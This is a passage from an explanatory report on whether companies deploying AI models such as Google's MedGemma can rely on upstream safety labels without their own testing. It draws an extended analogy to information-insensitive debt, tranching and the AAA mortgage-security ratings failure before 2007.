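# Can deployers rely on upstream AI safety labels without inspecting the model?

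## What a deployer receives from an upstream developer

Most companies that sell a product built on a large AI model obtain the model from another organisation, adapt it to their purpose, and rely partly on the original developer's published documents for assurance that it is safe. Economists have for decades studied a similar practice in markets where traders accept a security without examining what backs it.

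Suppose a firm that writes software for clinics is building an assistant to answer doctors' questions about treatment. It downloads MedGemma, a family of medical models that Google releases free of charge, or rents it on Google's cloud service. The firm trains the model further on clinical guidelines, adds a chat window, and sends its customers a brochure that cites Google's safety tests. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) describes a real assistant adapted from MedGemma, Qmed Asia's askCPG, which is a conversational guide to more than 150 Malaysian clinical practice guidelines.

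In this arrangement, Google is the upstream developer, which trains and releases the model others build on. The software firm is the deployer, which puts a product built on that model into use. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organisation upstream of another when it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. They started from 36 large model providers, searched public documents, and found links among about 9,700 organisations, many of which are upstream in one relationship and downstream in another.

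### From training to product

The developer first pre-trains a neural network on a very large body of text, often with images, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the material well. A model at this stage can continue a text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or refuse harmful ones. The developer therefore trains it again on examples of good answers and refusals, and on people's judgements of its replies. The part of this second round that concerns harmful requests is called safety training.

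According to the *MedGemma 1 model card*, Google made MedGemma by further training Gemma 3, one of its general models, on medical text and images. Google offers the smallest version, with four billion weights, both with and without training to follow instructions, and recommends the instruction-trained one for most applications.

The developer then releases the model, either by publishing the weights for anyone to download or by keeping them and selling access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a deployer's software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. Here, "base model" means the released model that a deployer starts from, obtained by either route, which has usually had safety training already. Engineers more often use the term for a model that has only been through pre-training and does not reliably refuse anything.

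The deployer then fine-tunes the model, wraps it, or does both before releasing the product to customers. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. Wrapping adds the deployer's own instructions, documents, filters and tools around the model without changing the weights.

How a deployer gets a model determines what it can see and change. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement between downloading a model and simply renting one, in which the upstream provider supplies the model and the computers for fine-tuning, and the downstream firm supplies data and industry knowledge.

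| How the deployer gets the model | What it can see | What it can change | What the upstream developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads the weights | The weights, and every input and output | Anything, including the effects of safety training | Most of the training data and the test questions |
| Fine-tunes on the provider's computers | Its own training examples, inputs and outputs | The weights, but only through those examples | The weights themselves |
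| Rents the model unmodified | Inputs and outputs | The wrapping | The weights, and the choice of when to update them |

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, observe that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and an open-weight model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The company ends up with a formal report about ordinary stress. The language model followed its instructions, and a test of that model alone would have found nothing wrong. Publishing the weights lets an auditor study the model, but not the database or the outside service.

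According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users understand best how they will use a system and how a failure would affect them, but they may know nothing about weaknesses that someone further up the chain has already identified. For example, a doctor knows what a wrong dose does to a patient but may not know which kinds of question Google never tried on its model.

### What a safety label asserts

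Upstream developers try to close this gap mainly by giving deployers documents. In this report, a safety label is any upstream statement that a model is safe in some respect. The most common is the model card, a document published with a model that describes its training, uses, test results and limits. Developers of the largest models often publish a longer system card, which also covers the safeguards around the model. A label can be as short as a single test score, such as the share of harmful test requests that a model declines (its refusal rate). It can also be a certificate from an outside body stating that a model or its maker has met some standard.

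The same package often includes a licence, which serves a different purpose. According to The Decoder's *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis*, MedGemma's terms require approval as a medical device before anyone uses the weights for direct diagnosis or treatment, and they oblige developers to pass such restrictions on to third parties. Google accepts no liability. These terms assign duties and liability but contain no findings about how the model behaves.

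A label covers only the results that a named version of a model gave on certain tests, under certain conditions, by a certain date. MedGemma's model card shows why each of these details matters.

Google released the four-billion-weight model on 20 May 2025 and repaired it on 9 July, because a missing token (a unit of the model's vocabulary) had slightly degraded its performance on text and images together. A firm that downloaded the weights in June still has the faulty copy unless it has since downloaded the repaired one. If a firm rents access instead, the provider can install a repair for every customer at once, but it can also make any other change. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, point out that an upstream update may break products built on the earlier model or make them behave unexpectedly.

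Google tested for child safety, for content such as harassment and violence, for bias and stereotyping, and for general medical harms, including inaccurate information. It reports minimal policy violations and safe levels of performance, but the sentence reporting safe levels names only the first three categories and omits medical harms, which a clinic would care about most. Google ran the tests mostly in English, and without safety filters, so the results describe the model rather than a product with filters. It had neither evaluated nor optimised the model for multi-turn conversations. The clinic supplier's chat assistant holds such conversations, so the supplier's brochure has no Google evaluation to cite for that use.

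The same model can score differently on the same questions depending on how it is tested. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the text-only MedGemma with 27 billion weights scored 87.7 per cent when it answered without worked examples and 89.8 per cent under a "best of five" procedure. The effect can be much larger for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, reports in *More compute, more capability* (2026) that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the field seems to advance. A label that says an agent cannot do some dangerous task therefore means little to a reader who does not know what limit was used in the test.

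### What a model can do and what it tends to do

An exam score is a claim about a model's capability, or what it can do, while a refusal rate is a claim about its propensity, or what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI suggests considering propensities as well as capabilities. The rest of this discussion uses the plainer word "behaviour" for propensity.

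A capability claim is about whether a system can succeed under favourable circumstances. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition from earlier work, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A behaviour claim is about what the system does in use, where even a capable system may not try, or may try something nobody wanted. A perfect exam score could show that the clinic's assistant is capable of working out a child's dose from the child's weight, but it would not show whether the assistant asks for the weight or guesses when the doctor forgets to give it.

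Capabilities also differ from tendencies in that more capability never makes a model worse at the task in question, whereas most tendencies can cause failure by being either too strong or too weak. An assistant that declines every request, for example, has a perfect refusal rate but is useless to a doctor. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) estimates, for each task, the range within which a tendency does no damage, and predicts failure on either side of it. The dosing problem is an instance of one of the four tendencies it studied, a model's readiness to answer questions beyond its knowledge. Capability and tendency together predicted performance better than either alone.

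They also criticise the usual behaviour tests, for reasons that bear directly on labels. Such tests tend to reduce behaviour to one number that depends on the mix of situations the testers chose. Many ask the model hypothetical questions instead of placing it in a situation with consequences. The tests also often fail to distinguish ability from willingness. A model that produces no recipe for a poison may have declined, or may not know one. A deployer about to train the model further would want to know which, because extra data could supply the missing knowledge and a different kind of training could erode the refusal.

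MedGemma's model card reports capability and behaviour separately, and gives much more detail on capability. The capability results fill several tables. On MedQA, the smallest model scores 64.4 per cent, compared with 50.7 for the general model it came from. On questions about patient records, it scores 67.6 per cent, compared with the general model's 70.9, so the medical training made it worse there. The behaviour results take up one short paragraph and include no rates.

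### Why anyone wants a claim that needs no checking

A deployer could test everything itself, but American money before the Civil War shows why it would rather not. Hundreds of private banks issued their own notes, which lost value as they travelled. In *Interview with Gary Gorton* (Clement, 2010), the Yale economist gives the example of a ten-dollar note from a New Haven bank that might fetch $9.50 in a New York shop. Somebody had to work out the discount each time. *The Information View of Financial Crises* (Dang, Gorton and Holmstrom, 2019) quotes a nineteenth-century account of a merchant doing this. He looked the note up in a newspaper called a "detector" and studied it for two or three minutes. He took dirt as a good sign because it suggested long circulation, and pinholes because banks filed their notes on pins.

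All this effort made the notes poor money. It took time, and either side could suspect that the other knew more about the issuing bank and was taking advantage. People wanted a note that a shopkeeper in Wisconsin would accept without question, and according to Gorton they got it when the federal government began issuing its own in the 1860s.

Economists call such a claim information-insensitive, meaning that its value to the holder hardly depends on anything the holder could learn by examining it, so there is little reason to investigate. Large parts of modern finance rely on these claims. Gorton describes traders who renew $40 to 50 billion of short-term loans in an hour and a half, each secured on bonds that neither side examines. In *Understanding the role of debt in the financial system*, Holmstrom (2015) treats "no questions asked" as the sign of a healthy money market. Financial engineers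 make claims information-insensitive chiefly by arranging for other investors to take the first losses.

The deployer's reasons are much the same as the merchant's. Testing costs money, and the cost rises as models take on longer tasks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that a single run of one test for AI agents on a leading model can cost up to $2,829. A broader comparison of nine models on nine tests cost about $40,000. If a thousand deployers each repeated that single run on the same unaltered model, they would spend about $2.8 million on a result they could have shared from one run. The skill to test models is even scarcer than the money. Brown (2023) warns in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that small businesses selling to the public may lack the power, access or capability to deal with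 every risk in what they sell.

Many deployers could benefit from upstream testing. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counts about 2,700 models that their makers had tagged as derived from just four small base models, and Golden and Mahvar put MedGemma's downloads in the millions. Cen and colleagues argue that the supply chain exists because of division of labour, and it would be odd if testing were the one task that every firm had to do for itself. But upstream testing saves deployers work only to the extent that what they use matches what was tested.

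### Reliance and truth

A deployer therefore has to decide when it is reasonable to release a product to customers based only on the upstream developer's label, without testing the model or the finished product.

Whether a deployer can reasonably rely on a label is separate from whether the label was true when it was written. Google's results may be accurate, but a clinic whose doctors type in Malay would still be unwise to rely on tests run mostly in English. Relying on a label can also be reasonable when the label is wrong. For example, a deployer that uses a model only to sort appointment letters, with a clerk reading every one, might reasonably skip its own tests even if the model card contains an error.

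Upstream developers often decline to offer the stronger assurance. Golden and Mahvar write that their benchmark figures do not imply that MedGemma is "safe to use in any given medical application", and Google tells developers to validate the model for their own use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that whoever fine-tunes a model test its safety again, even after changes that seem minor, and mark which parts of the original documentation still hold. A deployer who fine-tunes a model and follows this advice fully would lose much of the saving that made the label attractive.

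Dang and colleagues point out that a holder may have no reason to investigate, either because nothing it could find would make much difference or because finding out costs too much. The clinic's supplier may well skip its tests because of their cost, while its customers' patients remain fully exposed to whatever the tests would have found.

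## Senior debt: a claim built so that nobody needs to investigate

Holmstrom uses the pawnshop to explain how someone can lend without knowing what the collateral is worth. He dates the earliest records of pawnbroking to China around 650 AD, more than a thousand years before American banks issued their own notes. The brokers were Buddhist monks, whose morals eased customers' fear of losing their goods.

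Suppose someone short of cash owns a watch that might sell for anything between $200 and $400. If they tried to sell it, they and the buyer would have to agree on a price, and each might suspect the other of knowing more about watches. A pawnbroker who lends $100 against the watch for a month avoids that argument. The broker needs only a safe lower bound on the watch's value, because selling it for even $200 would cover the loan if the owner failed to repay. The owner can accept a small loan because repaying it brings the watch back, in which case nobody ever finds out what it would have sold for.

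Lenders call the gap between the value of the security and the size of the loan a haircut. The gap is a buffer that absorbs losses before the lender does, and a loan with a large buffer is over-collateralised. Traders in short-term loans also rely on haircuts. In a repurchase agreement, or repo, the borrower sells the lender a bond and promises to buy it back soon, often the next day. If the borrower cannot pay, the lender sells the bond, as the pawnbroker sells the watch.

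### What an investigation is worth

Gary Gorton and George Pennacchi explained in 1990 why people want claims of this kind. Traders who know little lose money to traders who know more, so they look for a claim on which knowing more earns nothing. Dang, Gorton and Holmstrom (2020), in *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises*, note that the debt in the 1990 model carries no risk, so the model cannot produce a crisis, and that Gorton and Pennacchi did not formally show that debt was the best contract for the purpose. The later theory allows for risky debt and starts from a measure of what an investigation is worth.

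Let x be the eventual value of the asset behind a claim, s(x) the amount the claim then pays, and p the price a buyer is asked for it. E stands for the average over all the possible values of x, weighted by their chances. The measure has two parts:

π_L = E[max(p − s(x), 0)]

π_R = E[max(s(x) − p, 0)]

If the price looks fair or cheap, a buyer who does not investigate will accept the claim. Investigating then helps only by revealing cases where the claim would pay less than its price, and π_L is the average loss the buyer avoids by knowing about them in advance. If the price looks too high, that buyer will refuse, and investigating helps only by revealing cases where the claim would pay more than its price. The average profit from those cases is π_R.

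The value of investigating is the smaller of π_L and π_R. At a fair price, where p equals the average payment, the two are equal because the shortfalls and surpluses cancel out. A buyer investigates when this value exceeds the cost of investigating. Dang and colleagues call a claim information-insensitive only if nobody would profit from investigating and everybody knows this. The second requirement matters because a buyer who only suspects that the seller has investigated will still hesitate.

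### Four possible values

In this example, an asset will be worth 40, 70, 100 or 130 with equal probability, so its expected value is 85, and investigating it costs 1. One investor buys debt with a face value of 40, which pays 40 or the value of the asset, whichever is less. If the asset is worth x, the debt pays s(x) = min(x, 40). Another investor buys about 47 per cent of the asset, a share that also has an expected value of 40. The table shows what each claim pays before and after bad news lowers every possible value of the asset by 30.

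| | Asset | Debt of 40 | Share | Asset after bad news | Debt after bad news | Share after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 40 | 40 | 18.8 | 10 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Second worst | 70 | 40 | 32.9 | 40 | 40 | 18.8 |
| Second best | 100 | 40 | 47.1 | 70 | 40 | 32.9 |
| Best case | 130 | 40 | 61.2 | 100 | 40 | 47.1 |
| Expected value | 85 | 40 | 40 | 55 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| Value of investigating | 15 | 0 | 7.1 | 15 | 5.6 | 7.1 |

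Before the news, the debt always pays 40, so there is nothing useful to learn about it and π_L is zero. The share pays about 21.2 less than its price in the worst case and 7.1 less in the second worst. Each case has a one-in-four chance, so π_L for the share is about 7.1, and its buyer investigates.

Dang, Gorton and Holmstrom prove that, among all claims with the same expected payment, the value of investigating is lowest for debt. When the asset is worth less than the face value, debt pays out all of it. No claim can pay more than the asset is worth, so none can leave its buyer with a smaller shortfall in these cases. In exchange, the debt holder gives up everything above the face value of 40 when the asset does well.

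Somebody else owns that remainder, which pays 0, 30, 60 or 90 and has an expected value of 45. Investigating it is worth 15, the same as investigating the whole asset. Splitting the asset therefore only shifts the need to study it to the owner of the junior claim, who is paid last and so takes the first losses.

After the bad news, the debt pays only 10 in the worst case. Its fair price drops to 32.5, a smaller percentage fall than the share's, and a buyer at that price would overpay by 22.5 one time in four. Investigating is now worth about 5.6, well above its cost of 1, so the debt buyer investigates too. The share's buyer was already investigating and continues to do so. A debt holder who had no reason to investigate can therefore gain a strong one, even though the debt has kept four-fifths of its value.

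Now suppose the holder needs cash and wants to avoid an investigation. It can raise at most 14, by offering a smaller promise of about 15.3 secured on the debt. That promise pays 10 in the worst case and about 15.3 otherwise, so it is worth 14, and it lowers the value of investigating to exactly 1. The holder keeps the rest of its claim but cannot turn it into cash that day.

Dang and colleagues give a similar example with a continuous range of values. A bank owns debt with a face value of 1 and needs 0.3 in cash. Bad news cuts the debt's value to 0.68, still more than twice what the bank needs, but the bank can raise only 0.244 without prompting the buyer to investigate. After worse news, the debt is worth 0.4 and the bank can raise only 0.04. In both cases the bank is solvent but cannot raise enough this way to pay. If it needs the cash urgently enough, it does better to ask for the full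 0.3 and let the buyer investigate, even though there is more than a one in three chance that the buyer then refuses to buy.

The theory also explains why repo lenders often respond to a riskier loan by demanding a larger haircut rather than more interest. Suppose the security will be worthless with probability q. The value of investigating a loan of size L is then q × L. If investigating costs 1, a lender has no reason to investigate a loan of up to 50 when q is 2 per cent, but only up to 10 when q is 10 per cent. A larger haircut can remove the reason to investigate by making the loan smaller, while a higher interest rate would only compensate the lender for the risk. Borrowers can also add security, swap it for something less risky or promise to repay sooner.

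These repairs work only up to a point. According to Holmstrom, a shorter loan is less sensitive to information than a longer one while the buffer is large, but more sensitive once the buffer is nearly gone. Lenders therefore switch from trust to suspicion more sharply with the short-term loans they trust most.

### Pools, tranches and debt on debt

Investors rarely accept a single mortgage without investigating it. Financial firms pool many loans and divide the income into tranches, which are claims paid in a fixed order. The senior tranche is paid first and takes losses last.

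To see what pooling adds, suppose there are two loans, each of which repays 100 nine times in ten and otherwise nothing. A claim on one of them is worth 90, and investigating it is worth 9. If one firm pools both loans and sells a senior claim to the first 100 they pay, the buyer loses only if both loans fail. If the loans fail independently, that happens once in a hundred times, so the claim is worth 99 and investigating it is worth 0.99, just below an investigation cost of 1. If the loans always fail together, the senior claim is no better than a claim on a single loan, and investigating it is again worth 9. The two cases differ only in how the loans' failures are related.

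Lenders then borrow against the tranches, which produces debt backed by debt. Dang and colleagues find this arrangement throughout the history of money. State bonds backed many American banknotes before the Civil War, loans back bank deposits, and bonds back repos. In their model, a bank lends to a project knowing that it will need cash before the project pays off. It then borrows that cash from a third party, who can pay to investigate the project. The bank does best to hold debt and issue debt against it, partly because debt loses less value than other claims when bad news arrives.

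The four-value example shows this. At the start, a bank holding the debt of 40 can raise the full 40 without questions, while one that had spent the same 40 on the share could raise about 22.8. After the bad news, the debt holder can raise 14 and the shareholder 8.7.

Each layer also loses information. A loan officer approving a mortgage can look at the borrower's income and the state of the house. The buyer of a tranche might have only a credit rating and summary figures for the pool, and a lender who accepts the tranche as collateral for an overnight loan may look at little more than the rating and a recent price. Holmstrom explains that the terms of the original loan gave nobody a reason to work out exactly what the collateral was worth. When that loan is used as collateral for another, the value is even harder to recover because it is now two steps away. This saves everybody work as long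 as the buffers hold, but if they fail, no one in the chain has the information needed to set a new price.

### When ignorance helps a market

A pawnbroker and a customer can do business even if one of them knows far more about watches, as long as the buffer is large enough. When the buffer is thinner, knowing more becomes an advantage, and Holmström argues that the market may then work better if nobody has that knowledge. He calls this state symmetric ignorance, meaning that neither side knows materially more than the other about what backs the claim. An early draft of the theory, *Opacity and the Optimality of Debt for Liquidity Provision* (Dang, Gorton and Holmström, 2009), even concluded that trade and welfare are highest when neither party has any information about future payments.

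This argument goes against the usual advice that markets need transparency. Holmstrom accepts that advice for shares, whose price is supposed to reflect everything known about a company. A lender with a buffer does not need such a price. Publishing more can even do harm, because experts will interpret the new facts better than other traders, who then have reason to fear trading with the experts.

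Some sellers deliberately limit what buyers can learn about the goods. De Beers sells diamonds in envelopes sorted by weight, colour, shape and quality. Buyers may check that an envelope fits its description, but if they try to pick out the best stones, they lose the right to buy in future. American car dealers buy used cars at auctions where each sale lasts about a minute and a half, which leaves time for only a glance under the bonnet. Both arrangements save time and stop experts from leaving the worst goods to everyone else. But limiting inspection is not enough when the seller has sorted the goods and might cheat, so the diamond buyers also depend on De Beers's reputation for honest trading and on a long relationship that either side would be worse off losing.

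Holmstrom also gives an example from the European debt crisis. In 2011 regulators published details of banks' balance sheets so that investors could judge what a Greek default would cost. Markets calmed down only after Mario Draghi, the head of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes", without giving figures that anyone could dispute. Holmstrom takes this as evidence for the value of vagueness. But he also mentions that investors believed Germany stood behind the promise, so the episode may equally show the value of a very large buffer.

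Holmstrom does not recommend opacity everywhere. Money market funds, which many savers treat like bank accounts, used to report the value of their holdings only quarterly and a month late. The delay gave a fund time to recover from a bad day, but he thinks it made the panic worse when a fund could not recover. Gorton and Zhang (2025), in *Why Financial Crises Recur*, likewise argue that banks need opacity to produce short-term debt, and that holders can run from this debt all at once.

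Philipp Hildebrand, a former head of the Swiss central bank, was one of two economists who replied to Holmstrom in the same publication. He pointed to European rules adopted after the crisis that make a failing bank's creditors bear losses. Those creditors now sometimes face the same risks as shareholders, so it is rational for them to ask what assets would be left to pay them. This fits the theory well, because creditors have a reason to investigate once losses could use up the buffer that protects them.

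Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden of the University of Mannheim thought that Holmstrom's account put too much weight on information. A shareholder who loses confidence worries about this year's return, but a short-term lender must decide whether to leave the whole loan in place. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the loan is 20 times the annual interest. Lenders may therefore withdraw because they expect others to withdraw, even if nobody has investigated or learned anything new.

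The longest-running objection comes from Anat Admati of Stanford and Martin Hellwig of the Max Planck Institute in Bonn. In *Bank Leverage, Welfare, and Regulation* (Admati and Hellwig, 2018), they complain that economists who praise information-insensitive debt pay little attention to the risk that the borrower becomes insolvent. A deposit is useful as money only while the bank can pay. They also doubt that the buffer protecting the lender will last. A bank with many small creditors can borrow from a new lender by offering high interest and some of its best assets as security. This leaves fewer assets to back the existing creditors' claims, though they took no part in negotiating the new loan.

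Holmstrom responds to calls for more bank equity, the shareholders' money that takes losses first, by arguing that it has a drawback. With a fixed stock of security, banks can make debt safer only by issuing less of it. Admati and Hellwig (2024), in *The Parade of the Bankers’ New Clothes Continues*, reply that the stock is not fixed. A bank can sell new shares, buy more assets with the proceeds and keep all its deposits, which are then safer and more useful as money.

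The arithmetic in the worked example supports Admati and Hellwig, and also shows why banks resist raising more equity. After the bad news, suppose the bank raises 30 from new shareholders and keeps it in cash. Its assets are again worth 40, 70, 100 or 130, so the debt is again certain to pay 40 and nobody needs to investigate it. But the old shareholders' stake, worth 22.5 before the new money came in, is now worth 15. The other 7.5 has gone to the creditors, whose claim has risen in value from 32.5 to 40. Admati and Hellwig conclude that shareholders will rarely volunteer for this and that regulators have to require it. Holmstrom's position is similar in practice, since he also favours higher capital requirements, together with regular stress tests.

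Another drawback of debt that holders accept without investigating is that someone else has to restrain the people who issue it. Some banking economists defend short-term debt on the grounds that watchful creditors keep managers honest by threatening to withdraw their money. Admati and Hellwig (2013), in *Does Debt Discipline Bankers?*, observe that the same creditors cannot watch constantly and also be untroubled enough to treat their claims as cash.

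### Losses the measure leaves out

The theory explains why people can trade a claim without asking questions, but it does not establish that the claim is safe. If investigating the debt after the bad news cost 6 instead of 1, the buyer would not investigate, because doing so would still be worth only about 5.6. The debt would again be information-insensitive by the definition above, but someone who paid 32.5 for it would still have a one-in-four chance of getting back only 10.

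Dang, Gorton and Holmstrom call such a claim "safe" only in the sense that investigating it costs more than the information is worth, and they add that an infinite cost of investigating would be best for trading. A trader who will sell the claim tomorrow may be content with that. But whoever holds it when the asset fails takes the loss, whether or not investigating beforehand would have been worth the cost. The holders of top-rated mortgage securities were in that position between 2007 and 2009.

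### Five conditions for safe reliance

A holder can rely safely on an unexamined claim only if there is little to lose, however costly it is to investigate. The pawnshop, the model and the objections to both yield five conditions for safe reliance, each with a possible counterpart for a company that deploys an AI model.

1. **A buffer takes losses first.** The debt of 40 needed no investigation while even the worst outcome left enough to pay it, and needed one as soon as that stopped being true. The AI counterpart would be a safeguard outside the model, such as a filter or a clerk who reads every output, that stops a failure before it harms anyone.

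2. **Losses lie on one scale.** The asset's value is a single sum of money, so a buffer of 30 covers a loss of 30 whatever caused it. For an AI model, there would have to be a common measure of harm on which a good record of refusing to explain poisons could make up for a habit of guessing children's doses.

3. **The holder's handling does not change what backs the claim.** The formulas take the possible values of the asset as given, and they can do so because a pawnbroker leaves the watch in a drawer and the buyer of a bond does nothing to the mortgages behind it. The equivalent would be a model whose tested behaviour stayed the same after the deployer had fine-tuned it or wrapped it in a product.

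4. **Ignorance is symmetric.** Someone who knows which claims are bad can sell those and keep the rest, so a holder who does not look is safe only if the other side has not looked either. With AI, the upstream developer, the deployer and anybody trying to misuse the product would all have to know about equally little of the model's weaknesses.

5. **Failures are not strongly correlated.** The senior claim on two loans was nearly certain to pay when the loans failed independently, and no better than a single loan when they failed together. Products built on the same base model would have to fail at different times and for different reasons, so that one flaw or one newly discovered attack did not affect them all.

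## AAA mortgage securities before and after 2007

Few buyers of AAA mortgage securities studied the underlying mortgages. They relied on the rating, the top grade that agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch give to debt they consider almost certain to be repaid. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reports that 37,000 American securities made by pooling and tranching had this grade by mid-2007. Worldwide, about 60 per cent of such products were AAA, compared with less than 1 per cent of corporate bonds.

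### One loan in two pools

Specialist lenders offered subprime mortgages, which are loans to home buyers who fall below the usual credit standards. Gorton and Metrick (2012), in *Securitized banking and the run on repo*, explain that these loans typically had a fixed interest rate for two or three years, followed by a steep rise that more or less forced the borrower to refinance. Borrowers could refinance easily as long as the house had gained value.

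The lender soon sells the loan to a bank. The bank adds it to a pool of several thousand mortgages, which it transfers to a company that exists only to hold them. That company pays for the mortgages by selling tranches, most of them rated AAA. About 80 per cent of the subprime mortgages made in 2005 and 2006 were financed this way.

The middle tranches, rated around BBB, are harder to sell. The bank therefore collects middle tranches from many pools into a second pool and divides that into tranches too. The result is one kind of collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and most of its tranches again receive AAA or AA ratings. The family's loan now supports two kinds of AAA security, one with a first claim on the mortgages and another backed by thin middle tranches from many pools. According to Moody's figures that Coval and colleagues cite, the share of CDOs backed by other structured securities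 rose from 2.6 per cent in 1998 to 55 per cent in 2006.

### How an error grows at the second layer

A simple example shows why the two sorts of AAA security differ. Suppose each pool contains three loans, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing. The senior tranche loses money only if all three loans fail, and the middle tranche loses money if at least two do. A second security combines the middle tranches of two such pools, and its senior claim loses money only if both middle tranches do.

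The first column below shows what an analyst would calculate by assuming that loans fail independently. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of loans fail in four years out of five, and 30 per cent fail in the fifth, when house prices fall everywhere. The average failure rate is still 10 per cent, so the analyst is right about each loan's risk and wrong only about how the failures are related.

| Claim | Chance of loss, independent failures | Chance of loss, shared bad years | Increase |
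|---|---|---|---|
| One loan | 10% | 10% | none |
| Middle tranche, first pool | 2.8% | 4.9% | 1.8 times |
| Senior tranche, first pool | 0.1% | 0.55% | 5.5 times |
| Senior tranche, second pool | 0.08% | 0.94% | 12 times |

The analyst would rank the second pool's senior claim as the safest of the four, although it is nearly twice as risky as the first pool's senior claim.

Coval and colleagues ran a larger simulation with 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Each bond had a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within five years, in which case it paid half its face value. The junior tranche took the first 6 per cent of losses, the middle tranche the next 6 per cent, and the senior tranche the rest. The researchers then combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided it at the same points. The original estimate assumed a default correlation of 0.2 between bonds in the same pool, where 0 means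 their defaults are unrelated and 1 means they always default together.

| Tranche | Rating on the original estimate | If correlation is 0.6 | If 10% of bonds default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, first pools | AAA | BBB range | A range |
| Middle, first pools | BBB range | B range | CCC |
| Senior, second pool | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Middle, second pool | AAA | C | Below the scale |

When the default rate doubled, the senior tranche of the first pools lost 0.01 per cent of its expected payments, while the AAA middle tranche of the second pool lost half. The senior tranche of the second pool kept its rating at that point but fell to the B range at a default rate of 12.5 per cent. Even these results understate the risk, because the simulation treated defaults in different pools as unrelated, although real pools contained mortgages from the same regions and years.

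### Who paid for the ratings

Fitch's analysts knew that their model depended on rising house prices. In March 2007 the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked them what would happen if prices fell by 1 or 2 per cent a year for an extended period. According to the firm's chief executive, they answered that the model would break down completely and that the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. Moody's later admitted that a programming error had led it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of structured products.

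The bank selling a security paid for its rating, so it had an incentive to prefer a generous agency. By 2006 Moody's earned 44 per cent of its revenue from structured products, more than from corporate bonds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found messages in which one analyst complained that a model missed half of a deal's risk and added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". An AI developer that pays for its own safety certificate creates a similar conflict of interest.

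The conflict of interest probably explains only part of the failure. Companies also pay for the ratings on their ordinary bonds, and in 2005 a committee of central banks concluded that the agencies' need for a good reputation would restrain them equally in both markets. Coval and colleagues put more weight on the fact that agencies, regulators and investors did not understand that an error too small to matter for a single company's bond could ruin a tranche. Regulators made this mistake more harmful by letting banks hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones, so a bank could profit from the rating whether or not it was accurate.

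### Whether resale made lenders careless

The agencies' models used facts that lenders had recorded about borrowers. A lender can also learn things that it doesn't record, such as how secure an applicant's job is, but it has less reason to make the effort when it is about to sell the loan.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008) looked for this effect among borrowers with almost identical credit scores in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* The standard American score, FICO, summarises how someone has handled past debts. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, had advised caution about scores below 620. The study's premise is that private investors adopted the same cutoff, so a loan to someone with a score of 621 was easier to sell than one to someone with 619. If lenders had checked both applicants equally well, the 621 loan should have been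 at least as safe as the other.

The study covered more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006, concentrating on those for which borrowers had supplied little or no proof of income. On average, the number of these loans in securitised pools jumped by about 110 per cent at a credit score of 620. Loans just above that cutoff defaulted within two years more often than loans just below it, by half to one percentage point against an average of 5 per cent. Interest rates and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house did not jump at the cutoff. Among borrowers who had supplied full documents, the number of loans doubled at a different cutoff, 600, but default rates did not change. This makes sense if careful screening matters most when borrowers supply little paperwork.

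Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, object that the main data covered only loans that lenders had sold, so they cannot show whether lenders sold a larger share of their loans above the cutoff. Using records that also included loans lenders had kept, they found jumps in lending and defaults at scores of 620 and 660, but no matching jump in the share sold. They attribute the jumps to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which had told lenders to look harder at applicants below certain scores, and to widely used approval software that contained the same cutoffs. A closer look costs about the same for every applicant, so it makes sense for lenders to skip it above the score where the expected benefit no longer covers the cost. Lenders would then know less about a borrower with 621 than about one with 619, even if they never sold a loan.

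The two groups also disagree about laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey. Keys and colleagues found that the jump at 620 shrank while the laws were strictly enforced and came back after their repeal. They attribute this to the laws making loans harder to sell. Bubb and Kaufman reply that the laws restricted bad lending directly, and they found no effect on the share of loans sold. They were also criticised for mixing two separate markets. They respond that 18 per cent of the loans in their main sample had belonged to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac at one time and to a private securitiser at another.

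Bubb and Kaufman's objection makes it hard to attribute the extra defaults at 620 to resale, but other evidence does not depend on the cutoff in the same way. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) included loans that banks had kept and still found that resale affected screening of subprime borrowers with few documents. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig fitted a default model to loans from a period when lenders securitised relatively few of them. The model predicted too few defaults on later loans, especially among borrowers with low scores or little documentation. The recorded facts had become a worse guide because lenders had changed how they used their other information, so an analyst who relied on past data could calculate correctly and still be wrong.

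### Too few investors able to investigate

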